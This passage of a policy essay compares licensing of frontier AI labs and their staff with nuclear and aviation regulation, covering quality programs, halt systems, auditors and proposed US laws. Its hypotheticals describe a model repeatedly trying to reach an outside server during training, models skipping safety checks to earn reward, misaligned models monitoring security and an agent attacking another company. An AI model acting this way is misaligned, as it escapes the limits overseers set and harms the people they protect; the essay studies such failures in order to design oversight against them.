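| Independent quality staff (criterion I) | Safety staff who do not answer to the manager of the run | Partly: OpenAI has an advisory group, which leadership can overrule |
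| Design control (III) | Second-person review of training code, data and rewards | Partly: code review is routine in software, but no common standard covers training |
| Supplier checks (IV, VII) | Checks on purchased data and outside software | No common standard |
| Traceable materials (VIII) | Version records for datasets and saved models | Partly: the tools exist, but no common standard |
| Special processes (IX) | Training methods that have a known effect on behavior | No counterpart |
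| Hold points (X) | Approval before a model moves to the next stage | Yes, at OpenAI |
| Test control (XI) | Evaluation plans with limits set in advance | Partly: nine companies had capability thresholds |
| Calibrated instruments (XII) | Proof that an evaluation measures the intended danger | No accepted method for several dangers |
| Storage and shipping (XIII) | Protection and tracking of model weights | Partly: 11 policies covered security, with no common standard |
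| Corrective action (XVI) | Investigation of causes after an incident | Partly: OpenAI has an incident process |
| Audits (XVIII) | Checks by people from outside the team | No common standard |
| Emergency response plan (airlines) | A tested way to stop a run | Yes, at OpenAI |

### One training run under these rules

Suppose a lab spends six weeks using reinforcement learning to turn a model into a software agent. The run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each.

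Before starting a training run, the lab records the source, version and hash of every dataset. Nuclear companies trace steel in a similar way, by the number of the batch it was melted in. If a supplier admits during the run that somebody tampered with one batch of its data, the records show which checkpoints were trained on that batch, so the lab can go back to an earlier one. Without the records, the lab would have to guess which checkpoints were affected or throw away the run.

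In the second week, an engineer changes the reward so that the model scores higher for finishing tasks quickly. The change is only a few lines of code, but it is a design change because the reward shapes the model's behavior. A second engineer therefore checks the code, and the group that approved the original reward has to approve the new one. That group should consider whether the model will start skipping safety checks to finish sooner, because an ordinary code reviewer might confirm only that the program runs.

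The evaluation plan, written before training begins, states which tests the lab will run at each checkpoint and which results will stop training. For each test, the lab records the checkpoint, the prompts, the tools available to the model and the scoring method. If another model does the scoring, people must regularly grade a sample of the same answers to check its scores, just as a pressure gauge must be calibrated.

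The decision to stop a training run should belong to somebody whose pay and promotion do not depend on the schedule, and the lab should not punish that person for a false alarm. If a monitor flags the model's repeated attempts to contact an outside server at three o'clock one morning in the fifth week of a run, the person on duty has to decide whether to stop it. Idle chips cost $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day, so an engineer who reports to the manager of the run has an obvious reason to wait until morning.

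Appendix B gives quality staff less power than its reputation suggests. They must be free to identify problems and recommend solutions, but the appendix does not explicitly give them the power to stop work. It lets the company decide where to place hold points, beyond which work cannot continue without approval. An AI law should explicitly give quality staff the power to stop a run.

After the stop, the lab marks the latest checkpoint as defective so that no other team uses it. It keeps the weights for the investigation, limits who can copy them and logs every transfer. Investigators find that some training tasks were impossible without internet access, so the model had learned to look for a connection. The lab removes those tasks, because blocking that one server would leave the cause in place. It then returns to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared, repeats the relevant tests,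 and checks whether other teams have used the same tasks.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should mainly regulate the developer, because some dangers do not come from any one model. A lab could guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. A disloyal employee could sabotage the software that watches for dangerous behavior. Managers could quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. In all of these cases, the lab's released models might still pass every test.

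Danger can also come from combining models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a lab has a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. Each might pass its own review, but the agent could become dangerous if it were able to query the weaker model. Faults can also spread, for instance if a lab uses a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) to train later models or monitor the company's security.

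A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, so financial regulators supervise the whole institution. A hosted AI model is more like a bank's products, because its safety depends on monitoring and filters that the developer runs every day.

Regulating the company also avoids some arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase abilities or risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

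Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper describes options ranging from disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants, with intermediate steps such as requiring a chief risk officer who reports to the board. They endorse none of these options and do not propose a company license. A legislator can accept their whole argument and still think that no lab should need permission to operate.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split itself into several firms to stay below a spending threshold. They reply that courts and bank regulators already treat firms under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier labs that the split would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities could spread to companies far behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this, though they think the leading labs would still need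 special rules. A company license therefore works best alongside the power to designate individual models.

The claim that companies change more slowly than models holds for budgets but much less for procedures. OpenAI published its first guidelines for training safety cases and announced a new halt system within about two months. An agency that had certified the company in August would have had an outdated description by December. These changes were improvements, but a lab could weaken its controls just as quickly. Licensed labs should have to report significant changes promptly, as airlines report the departure of a manager, and the agency should return to check them.

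Under Part 50, nobody may transfer a nuclear license, even indirectly by selling the company, unless the NRC finds the new owner qualified and consents in writing. A bank that has lent money against a reactor also cannot simply take possession of it. An AI law needs similar rules for the sale of a lab and for lenders who accept model weights as collateral.

### Process and product

Certification does not guarantee that a company will comply with the rules or make a safe product. Boeing had a production certificate when it built the 737-9 MAX that lost a panel in flight in January 2024. Workers at the factory had opened the panel to repair some rivets and closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody had recorded the work, so no inspector knew to check it. The accident also shows why quality programs require records.

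Even perfect compliance with approved procedures would prove less at a lab than at a factory. Engineers trust an approved welding procedure because they have broken many test pieces and know how strong its welds are. Researchers have no comparable evidence about training methods. There is much stronger evidence that the right procedures produce secure files, isolated test environments and honest records. A company license would be good evidence of those things but only weak evidence about a model's character, so it should not replace tests of the model.

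Paperwork can also replace judgment, and an inspector who reads only a company's manuals may miss problems with its safety culture. Boeing voluntarily adopted a safety management system before the FAA required one. An expert panel ordered by Congress later reviewed more than 4,000 pages of the company's documents and interviewed over 250 people. In February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Some employees doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation.

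The best way to check the system is to test it in action. A regulator could plant a false alert during a real training run, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they took to stop the run. It could also ask for the history of a randomly chosen checkpoint and see whether the lab could produce the data records within an hour. These tests resemble an airline's proving flights and take less work than reading thousands of pages. They would not catch a lab that performed well in drills but ignored real warnings, so the regulator would also need to talk to employees in private.

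Appendix B offers some protection against useless paperwork because its controls are supposed to match each item's importance to safety. An AI law should likewise require more scrutiny for a change to the filter that blocks weapons advice than for a change to the color of a button. A full nuclear-style quality program would still be very expensive for a small lab, and the paperwork would leave engineers less time to look for real faults.

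### Airline or design office?

An air carrier certificate is an awkward fit for a frontier lab, because an airline mostly operates machines that another company designed, while a lab spends much of its effort designing and training new models. The European Union's design organization approval is a closer match. A company must normally obtain one from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency before it can get a European type certificate. The FAA has no such requirement.

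To get the European approval, the company must show that it has competent staff and a "design assurance system". Specialists who did not prepare a piece of evidence must check whether it shows compliance with the rules, and the company must monitor whether the system works. In return, the company can classify design changes as major or minor and approve the minor ones itself. The agency still decides on the type certificate for each new design.

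This arrangement would suit a lab that updates its models nearly every week. The regulator would examine the lab's training and evaluation methods once, then let the lab approve small changes within fixed limits. A new model, or an update that passed a capability threshold, would still go to the regulator. If the lab misclassified a change, the regulator could withdraw its right to approve changes long before it needed to close the lab. However, the lab would have a commercial reason to call every change minor. Regular checks of a random sample of its decisions would help.

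The airline comparison is still useful for the rest of a lab's work. A lab that sells access to a model through its own servers operates that model every hour of the day, and so does a lab whose engineers use a new model internally. Both activities require an accountable executive, trained staff on each shift and a rehearsed emergency plan. The most sensible company license would therefore combine the European design approval with an airline's operating duties. A lab that only published weights would need the design approval and strong security before release, but it would have few operations for the agency to supervise.

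### What California and New York already require

California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to produce part of what a license application would contain. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights, responds to safety incidents and ensures that its staff follow the framework. It must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, much like an airline's confidential reporting system. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

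The law has affected how companies describe their controls. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework includes investigating the root causes of incidents and a formal review at least every 12 months. But the framework applies its risk assessments to internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An airline's safety management system, by comparison, covers all the operations under its certificate.

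A developer can also lower its own standards. Under SB 53, it may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A nuclear company must get the NRC to accept any weakening of the commitments in its quality assurance program before making the change. California relies on embarrassment to deter developers from weakening their safeguards, and that may not be enough if their competitors are doing the same.

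New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. The state has already opened registration for these developers, but registration does not involve judging whether a company is competent.

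Neither state examines a lab before it begins a large training run. To turn the existing frameworks into a licensing system, a legislature would have to forbid labs to start such a run until an agency had reviewed the lab's framework and seen its controls work. Existing labs would need time to comply. The FAA gave aircraft manufacturers about three years to build safety management systems, which would be far too long for AI. A better law would require a working halt system and secure weights immediately, since leading labs already claim to have them, and allow several months for records and audits.

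## Choosing who does the checking

Someone has to plant the false alerts, ask for the checkpoint histories and talk to employees in private, and the results depend partly on who employs that person. Nuclear plant inspectors are government employees, while most of the people who check Boeing's designs for the FAA work for Boeing. Public companies hire outside accounting firms to audit their books. The AI proposals draw on all of these arrangements.

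### Inspectors with an office at the plant

The NRC stations resident inspectors, normally at least two, at every operating nuclear plant. They walk through the buildings, read the control room logs, and watch repairs and tests. Under Part 50, the owner must give them free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have, and nobody may announce their arrival unless the inspectors ask. The NRC normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they do not become too friendly with the staff.

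The plant's owner pays for inspections, but the NRC hires and assigns the inspectors. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, at roughly $300 for each hour of staff time. It publishes most of the inspectors' reports, apart from security matters. If the findings are bad, it can add inspections, fine the company or order the reactor to shut down.

Government inspectors can still miss things, and their superiors can be lenient. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The resident inspectors had not recognized years of warning signs. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that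 a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced that decision.

### How the FAA delegates to a manufacturer

Federal law lets the FAA delegate its examinations and findings to qualified private persons. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers. Since 2009, Boeing has worked under an organization designation authorization, which lets a company run a whole unit of such people. The process has six steps:

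1. The company applies, and the FAA approves a manual that sets out what the unit may decide and how.
2. The company selects experienced employees for the unit. They stay on its payroll but represent the FAA when they make findings.
3. For a new design, the company submits certification plans that list the applicable rules and explain how it will show compliance with each.
4. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to the unit.
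5. Members of the unit review the tests and analyses and make the delegated findings, while FAA staff supervise and check some of the work.
6. The FAA issues the type certificate, relying heavily on the unit's findings.

Delegation saves the government a lot of hiring. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members at the time of the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50 people. Boeing's engineers also knew its new systems better than any outsider. But they could know of a problem the FAA did not, and they worked for managers who wanted the aircraft approved on time.

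### The 737 MAX

Boeing first designed MCAS, the software that pushed down the 737 MAX's nose, for rare high-speed maneuvers. That version moved the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. One faulty sensor could now set it off repeatedly.

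According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing's unit at the start of the project and nearly nine-tenths by the end. The delegated work included approving the safety assessment for MCAS. Boeing did not send the FAA an updated assessment reflecting the new design, and key FAA engineers did not know how much stronger the software had become. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know that MCAS worked at low speeds, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

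In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. In its final report in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that at least four members of Boeing's delegated unit knew about the test and that none had told the FAA.

An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on members of the unit. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the members who answered reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA's own guidance also contributed to the crashes by letting manufacturers assume that pilots would react within seconds. But delegation removed the people most likely to question how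 Boeing had applied that assumption.

In the December 2020 reform that created the disclosure rules for flight software, Congress kept delegation but tightened the FAA's control over it. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit. Before delegating a finding on a critical design feature, it must check the company's assumptions about how people will behave. Supervisors who harass or pressure unit members face civil penalties.

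The FAA can also take back powers it has delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs and began issuing them itself. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume, but only in alternate weeks.

Like the FAA, an AI agency would be tempted to delegate, because the people who understand a new model best work for the lab that trained it. A lab could reasonably approve its own small updates, but it should not be the one to judge dangerous abilities or new safeguards, where the agency most needs a second opinion. MCAS also shows that delegation should end automatically when the design changes enough to undermine the original safety assessment.

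### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, gives the most detailed plan for outside checkers. Its July text would require each very large developer to retain a licensed independent verification organization, so the developer would choose its own checker and presumably pay it. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, but the bill does not prohibit a fee that depends on the result. It does prohibit such fees for the separate annual audit of whether a large developer has followed its own framework.

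The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems promptly on request, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose only narrow security rules on the verifier, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. Auditors of compliance with the framework would have a weaker position, because a developer could stop them from copying documents or even taking notes.

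At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft that the government had never seen. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. The verifier would also have seven days to report any new information that overturned an earlier favorable finding. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report, but the verifier would have no right to publish anything itself. The Under Secretary could review redactions that officials thought too broad.

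The bill would fine a developer for failing to answer the verifier's recommendations but not for failing to carry them out, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Auditors of smaller developers would not have this reporting duty.

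It is also odd to ask private verifiers to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate how often a filter fails, but deciding how much medical progress justifies a small chance of a pandemic is a political judgment. Congress or the regulator should set the acceptable level of risk, and verifiers should check only whether a developer has stayed within it.

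A verifier would lose its license if a developer it had verified turned out to be taking inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives verifiers a strong reason to be strict. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Lawsuits over deaths or serious injuries could go ahead only for willful misconduct, with a high standard of proof. Some protection makes sense, because no small firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. A better bill would cap damages for negligence instead of abolishing them.

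These details may change. Trahan released the November revision as a section-by-section summary, with the bill text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### Government evaluators in the lab

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the NRC's system of resident inspectors, since its evaluators would be government staff working inside AI companies. The companies would have no say in who tested their models, and the evaluators would report bad results to the Commerce Secretary, who could block a release. The final text should copy the NRC's rules on inspectors' access and rotation. It should also require the labs to pay for inspections so that the testers do not depend on yearly appropriations.

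Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act relies on private verification organizations, although its approval requirement would give the government the final decision. In September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Either the government or a private firm could employ a monitor who works inside a lab every day, so the bill needs to specify who hires and pays them. California's November proposals also include independent lab monitors, along with emergency shutdowns, as Hashim and colleagues reported.

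Khan thinks that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Ten evaluators at each lab would make only 50 people, fewer than half the number of NRC resident inspectors. Pay is a bigger obstacle than headcount, because ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000 and labs pay good researchers several times that. Congress has let bank regulators pay above the normal scale, and it could do the same here. Khan also warns that the strength of a testing requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release.

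### Anthropic's evaluators and Ball's private regulators

Anthropic's June framework would have developers bring in an independent evaluator. To keep evaluators honest, it suggests that the government could license them, rate their work or assign them to developers at random. Random assignment would be the strongest safeguard, because evaluators have less reason to be lenient if they can't lose a client by finding fault. But the framework leaves these safeguards as options for legislators to consider, and without random assignment developers would choose their own evaluators.

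Ball's 2025 plan gives private bodies much more power. The government would license them to write safety standards and certify developers, and developers could choose whether to take part. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If a private body ignored violations, the government could revoke its license, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid the laxest body.

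The threat to revoke a certifier's license might not be believable. If one body certified three of the five largest labs, revoking its license would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits, so officials would hesitate. Accounting similarly had only four large audit firms left after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. In 2005, prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, for selling illegal tax shelters, partly because an indictment might have left only three.

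The legal shield has another drawback. Khan, writing about OpenAI's proposal, argues that developers must be liable for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbor, for their other duties to have consequences. Ball's shield is narrower, but it covers misuse by customers, one of the main ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Offering it in exchange for certification makes sense only if the certifier is at least as demanding as a court would be.

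### The White House accord and Illinois's audits

Some labs will have auditors before Congress acts. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) announced a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House issued an executive order with it, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

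The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting in early December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then.

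The commitment to hire an auditor is easy to meet. Each company hires its own, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The published list of deadlines does not give auditors a right of access or require the results to be published, and breaking a voluntary promise is not illegal. The accord could still be useful if the auditors' contracts are good. A company that wanted to be believed would promise its auditor full access and let it send the same report to the government and the board.

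According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes SB 315 and the California and New York laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An Illinois audit therefore gives officials and the public information about a developer, but the developer does not need the auditor's approval to release a model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced Illinois's audit rules, but the November revision lets states go further.

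The questions to ask about any audit law are who hires and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and publish, and who must act on a bad report. A dash in the table marks a question that the arrangement, as announced or described, leaves open.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Access | Publication | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | The NRC | The plant's owner, through fees | Same as employees, unannounced | The NRC publishes most reports | The NRC |
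| FAA delegation since 2020 | The manufacturer, with FAA approval | The manufacturer | An employee's | No regular public report | The FAA |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers, July text | The developer, from licensed firms | Presumably the developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The developer publishes a redacted copy | The Secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | — | Evaluators work inside the company | — | The Secretary |
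| Ball's plan | The developer, from licensed bodies | Presumably the developer | Periodic audits | — | The private body, by withdrawing certification |
| White House accord | The company | The company | — | — | The company |

### Few evaluators, and the pull toward leniency

Few people are available to do this work. The outside groups best known for testing frontier models for catastrophic risks, such as METR and Apollo Research, have dozens of staff each, while the United States has more than 600,000 licensed accountants. The July FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by starting the verification duty no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organization with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no suitable organization applied.

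The best argument for private verifiers is that official tests are in a poor state, so a government that wrote one compulsory test now would probably write a bad one. Under the FRONTIER Act, each applicant for a license would propose its own methods and explain how it would keep them current. Several firms could then try different approaches, and the government could withdraw approval from methods that became obsolete. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace. Private firms can also hire faster and pay more than an agency can.

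But verifiers would compete for the labs' business, and labs would prefer lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could take the work elsewhere if they disliked the grade. Thousands of securities with the top rating later collapsed. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting, so it had a lot to lose from a dispute with its client. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act still lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events, and that oversight begins too late without them.

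An experiment in India suggests that auditors misreport mainly because of who hires them. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later it also paid them for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much random assignment achieved alone.

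Repeating a test on an AI model is harder than repeating a smokestack reading, because two competent evaluators may use different methods and both be right. Random assignment is also less effective when only three or four firms are qualified, because each lab will soon deal with all of them again and may later hire their staff. A law should therefore bar evaluators from consulting for the labs they examine and make them wait before taking jobs there.

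ARI and the other groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September wanted mandatory, independent audits. The most practical way to get them is to charge the labs a fee and let the regulator choose, pay and assign the checkers. A small government team could work permanently inside each large lab, as at a nuclear plant, and bring in licensed private firms for specialized tests. The regulator would get private expertise without letting a lab dismiss an examiner who found a problem. The regulator should also have a second team repeat a sample of each firm's tests, because a firm that expects someone to check its work is less likely to guess.

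## Deciding whether individuals need a license

An agency could license a lab and choose its examiners but still have no say over who is on duty when an alert comes in. The licensing rules for pilots and reactor operators show which jobs at a lab could sensibly require a personal license.

### What a pilot has to show

Under Part 61 of the federal aviation rules, an airline pilot normally needs at least 1,500 hours of flying, compared with 40 for a private pilot. Congress extended the higher minimum to first officers in 2010, after a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people, though both pilots already had more than 2,000 hours. Hours are easy to count but only roughly measure skill, so the FAA also tests applicants. They take a written exam on subjects such as weather, navigation and aircraft performance. An examiner then questions them and watches them handle engine failures, stalls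 and abandoned landings in an aircraft or a simulator. A rating for a new type of jet requires another practical test.

The checks continue for the rest of the pilot's career. Airline captains need a medical examination every year, or every six months from the age of 40. They also normally return to the simulator every six months for a check or more training. In exchange, the captain has final authority over the flight and may break the flying rules in an emergency, but only as far as the emergency requires.

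### What a reactor operator has to show

According to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, applicants complete the plant's own training program and then take a 75-question multiple-choice exam, with a pass mark of 80%. They also take an operating test, in which an NRC examiner walks them through the plant and watches them run its simulator. Senior operators, who direct the others, answer another 25 questions and take a harder operating test.

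Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, the license lasts six years and covers one facility. Operators at power reactors must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must spend 40 supervised hours on shift before working alone again. Operators also have a medical examination every two years, an operating test every year, and a retraining program that ends with a written exam. Each year they also rehearse events such as a loss of coolant, usually on the simulator.

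Plant procedures let the operator shut down the reactor when its safety is in doubt, without first asking a manager. Operators also have some authority over their employer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, which apply to reactors licensed under the new Part 53, allow a company to depart from its license conditions in an emergency only if a suitably licensed person approves.

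The government did not want to license nuclear plant operators at first. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing History*, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1954 that plant owners should train and monitor their own staff. Senator John Bricker answered that pulling the wrong lever might be of interest to "the public generally", and Congress made licensing compulsory. The commission then followed the example of pilot licensing.

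The early licenses did not guarantee competence. In 1975 Forrest Remick, who had worked as an operator and an examiner, complained that training concentrated on passing exams and relied too much on memory. Four years later, the licensed crew at Three Mile Island misread the signs of a coolant leak and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the pass mark from 70% to 80% and made more use of simulators. But an internal report in 1983 found that the agency was renewing licenses automatically to avoid a backlog, without giving any requalification exams.

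### Five conditions

A personal license does some good in these two industries because several things are true of the jobs:

- The person controls the hazard in real time. A captain's mistake can kill the passengers before a manager could step in, so the FAA has to judge the captain beforehand.
- The task is stable. A Boeing 737 will handle next year much as it does now, so last year's test still means something. When larger reactors began to run for longer without stopping, operators got less practice at starting them and shutting them down, and the regulator had to add retraining in 1973.
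- An examiner can test the skill. Remick's complaint was that good exam results did not prove that operators understood their reactor.
- The person can stop the operation. An operator who saw the danger but had to wait for permission would be little use, however well they had done in the exam.
- Losing the license hurts. A pilot without a certificate cannot get around the problem by changing airlines.

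The table applies these conditions to eight groups of people who build, check or use AI models. The scores are judgments about how labs work now, and the last column is based on the assumption that the law requires a license for the job.

| Candidate | Controls the hazard in real time | Stable task | Testable skill | Can stop the operation | Losing the license hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who designs training | No | No | No | Partly: own experiments only | Partly: other well-paid work is available |
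| Engineer running a large training run | Yes | Partly: the tools change | Partly: drills are possible | Yes, if the lab allows it | Yes |
| Executive who approves release | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff monitoring a deployed model | Yes | Partly: attacks change | Yes, with replayed incidents | Partly: often only one account or feature | Yes |
| Safety officer | Partly | Partly | Partly | Depends on the lab | Yes |
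| Outside evaluator | No | No | Partly: planted faults | No | Yes |
| Customer who deploys agents | Partly | No | Partly: basic knowledge | Yes, for its own agents | Partly |
| User | Partly | No | No | Only the user's own session | No |

Individual licensing best fits the engineers who run large training jobs and the staff who monitor deployed models. They watch a live system, have to decide quickly whether an alert is real, and can act on it. A regulator could test them with replayed logs of real incidents, mixed with false alarms so that a candidate who stopped the system at every alert would fail.

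Such an exam could be short. Suppose it has 20 independent scenarios and a candidate must handle at least 18 correctly. Someone who would handle 95% of such scenarios correctly passes about 92% of the time, while someone who would handle 70% passes about 4% of the time. The exam would separate these candidates well if the scenarios resembled what happens at work. Examiners would need to replace the scenarios often, because the models and the attacks change. Labs also use different tools, so the license should cover one lab's systems, just as a reactor operator's license covers a specific facility.

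A serious drawback of a duty license is that it gives a company somebody to blame. If a lab connects a poorly understood model to the internet and the engineer on duty takes four minutes to notice it attacking another company, the worst decision was to connect the model, which the lab did long before the shift began. The law should therefore not treat the engineer's license as a substitute for the lab's.

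The NRC has recently created a lighter kind of license that would make a sensible start for AI practitioners. Some reactors under Part 53 are designed to stay safe in an accident without human action. At these plants, the law firm Perkins Coie explains, "generally licensed reactor operators" replace individually licensed ones. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operators* provides that anyone employed in the job holds the license automatically. The NRC can still suspend it for one person, for example after dangerous conduct. The employer must ensure that its operators are qualified for a list of tasks, including starting a shutdown, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile.

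An AI agency could do the same for duty staff at large labs. It would approve each lab's training program and could remove individuals, without having to write a national exam for jobs that are only a few years old. But the NRC allowed the lighter license for reactors whose safety does not depend on their operators, and no lab has shown that its training runs are safe without human supervision. The general license should therefore be a first step toward individual exams, at least for people who supervise the most dangerous runs.

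### The executive, the evaluator and the customer

An executive who approves a release can also stop it, but an exam would be a poor test of how that person weighs a launch date against a warning. The agency can oversee executives through the company's certificate, by requiring the company to name its managers and rejecting unsuitable ones. It can handle safety officers who mainly write policy the same way. A safety officer who works on shift and has the power to halt a model should have a duty license.

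Airlines also employ licensed aircraft dispatchers, whose job is closer than a pilot's to approving a model's use. A dispatcher works on the ground, plans the flight and follows its progress. The dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for releasing the flight, and neither can release it alone. A lab could similarly require two signatures before its staff gave a new model more access, one from the head of the project and one from a qualified person outside it. This would be useful even if the second person did not have to pass a government exam.

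Outside evaluators cannot stop a model themselves, so licensing their firms meets most of the public's needs. A register of assessors, with the power to bar anyone who falsifies results, would meet the rest.

Customers who deploy agents are too numerous and varied for anything like a pilot's license. The FAA faced a similar problem with small drones. It requires commercial drone pilots to pass a written test, but not to log a minimum number of flight hours or hold a medical certificate. A similar short test could make sense for someone who connects agents to a power grid or a biology laboratory, though not for a shop that uses them to answer email. Licensing ordinary users would make no sense, because millions of people would need a license even to ask for a recipe, and a person who wanted help with a weapon could borrow someone else's account.

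### Why the designer is not like a pilot

The researcher who designs a model's training probably affects its safety more than anyone else in the table, yet scores badly. A pilot who pulls back on the controls sees the nose rise at once, but a researcher who changes a training reward may not learn the effect for weeks. By the time the change harms anyone, other people may be running thousands of copies of the model.

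Testing would be harder still. Flight examiners know how a pilot should handle an engine failure on takeoff, but nobody could write a similar answer key for new training methods, because their effects are still hard to predict. A researcher could do very well on an exam covering statistics, security and past accidents, yet still design a disastrous training run.

Aircraft design engineers are a closer counterpart in aviation, and the FAA does not generally license them. It relies instead on checks of their work. An AI agency can likewise examine the model and the lab's process for designing it.

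### When agents write the code

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading labs, which makes it even harder to say whose skill a license would certify. If 200 agents each change 300 lines an hour, and a careful engineer can review 300 lines an hour, the lab would need 200 engineers just to review the changes. A single licensed engineer who signed for all of the code would be vouching for it even though no person had read most of it.

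Licensing AI agents would not help, because they have no livelihood to lose and their developers may replace them within months. Any test of their competence should be part of approving the model. People still decide which systems the agents can reach, which changes they can make without asking, and when to shut them off. It makes more sense to license people for these decisions than for coding, and the engineer running the training run already makes many of them.

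Part 53 of the NRC's rules allows a reactor's output to follow demand if a protection system, an automated control system or a licensed person can immediately refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. This is a useful pattern for AI labs, which could let agents change training code with automatic limits for routine changes and a person on duty for the rest. If the agents' requests become too fast or too complicated for that person to understand, the lab needs to slow the agents down, because a better-qualified person couldn't follow them either.

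### The software engineering exam

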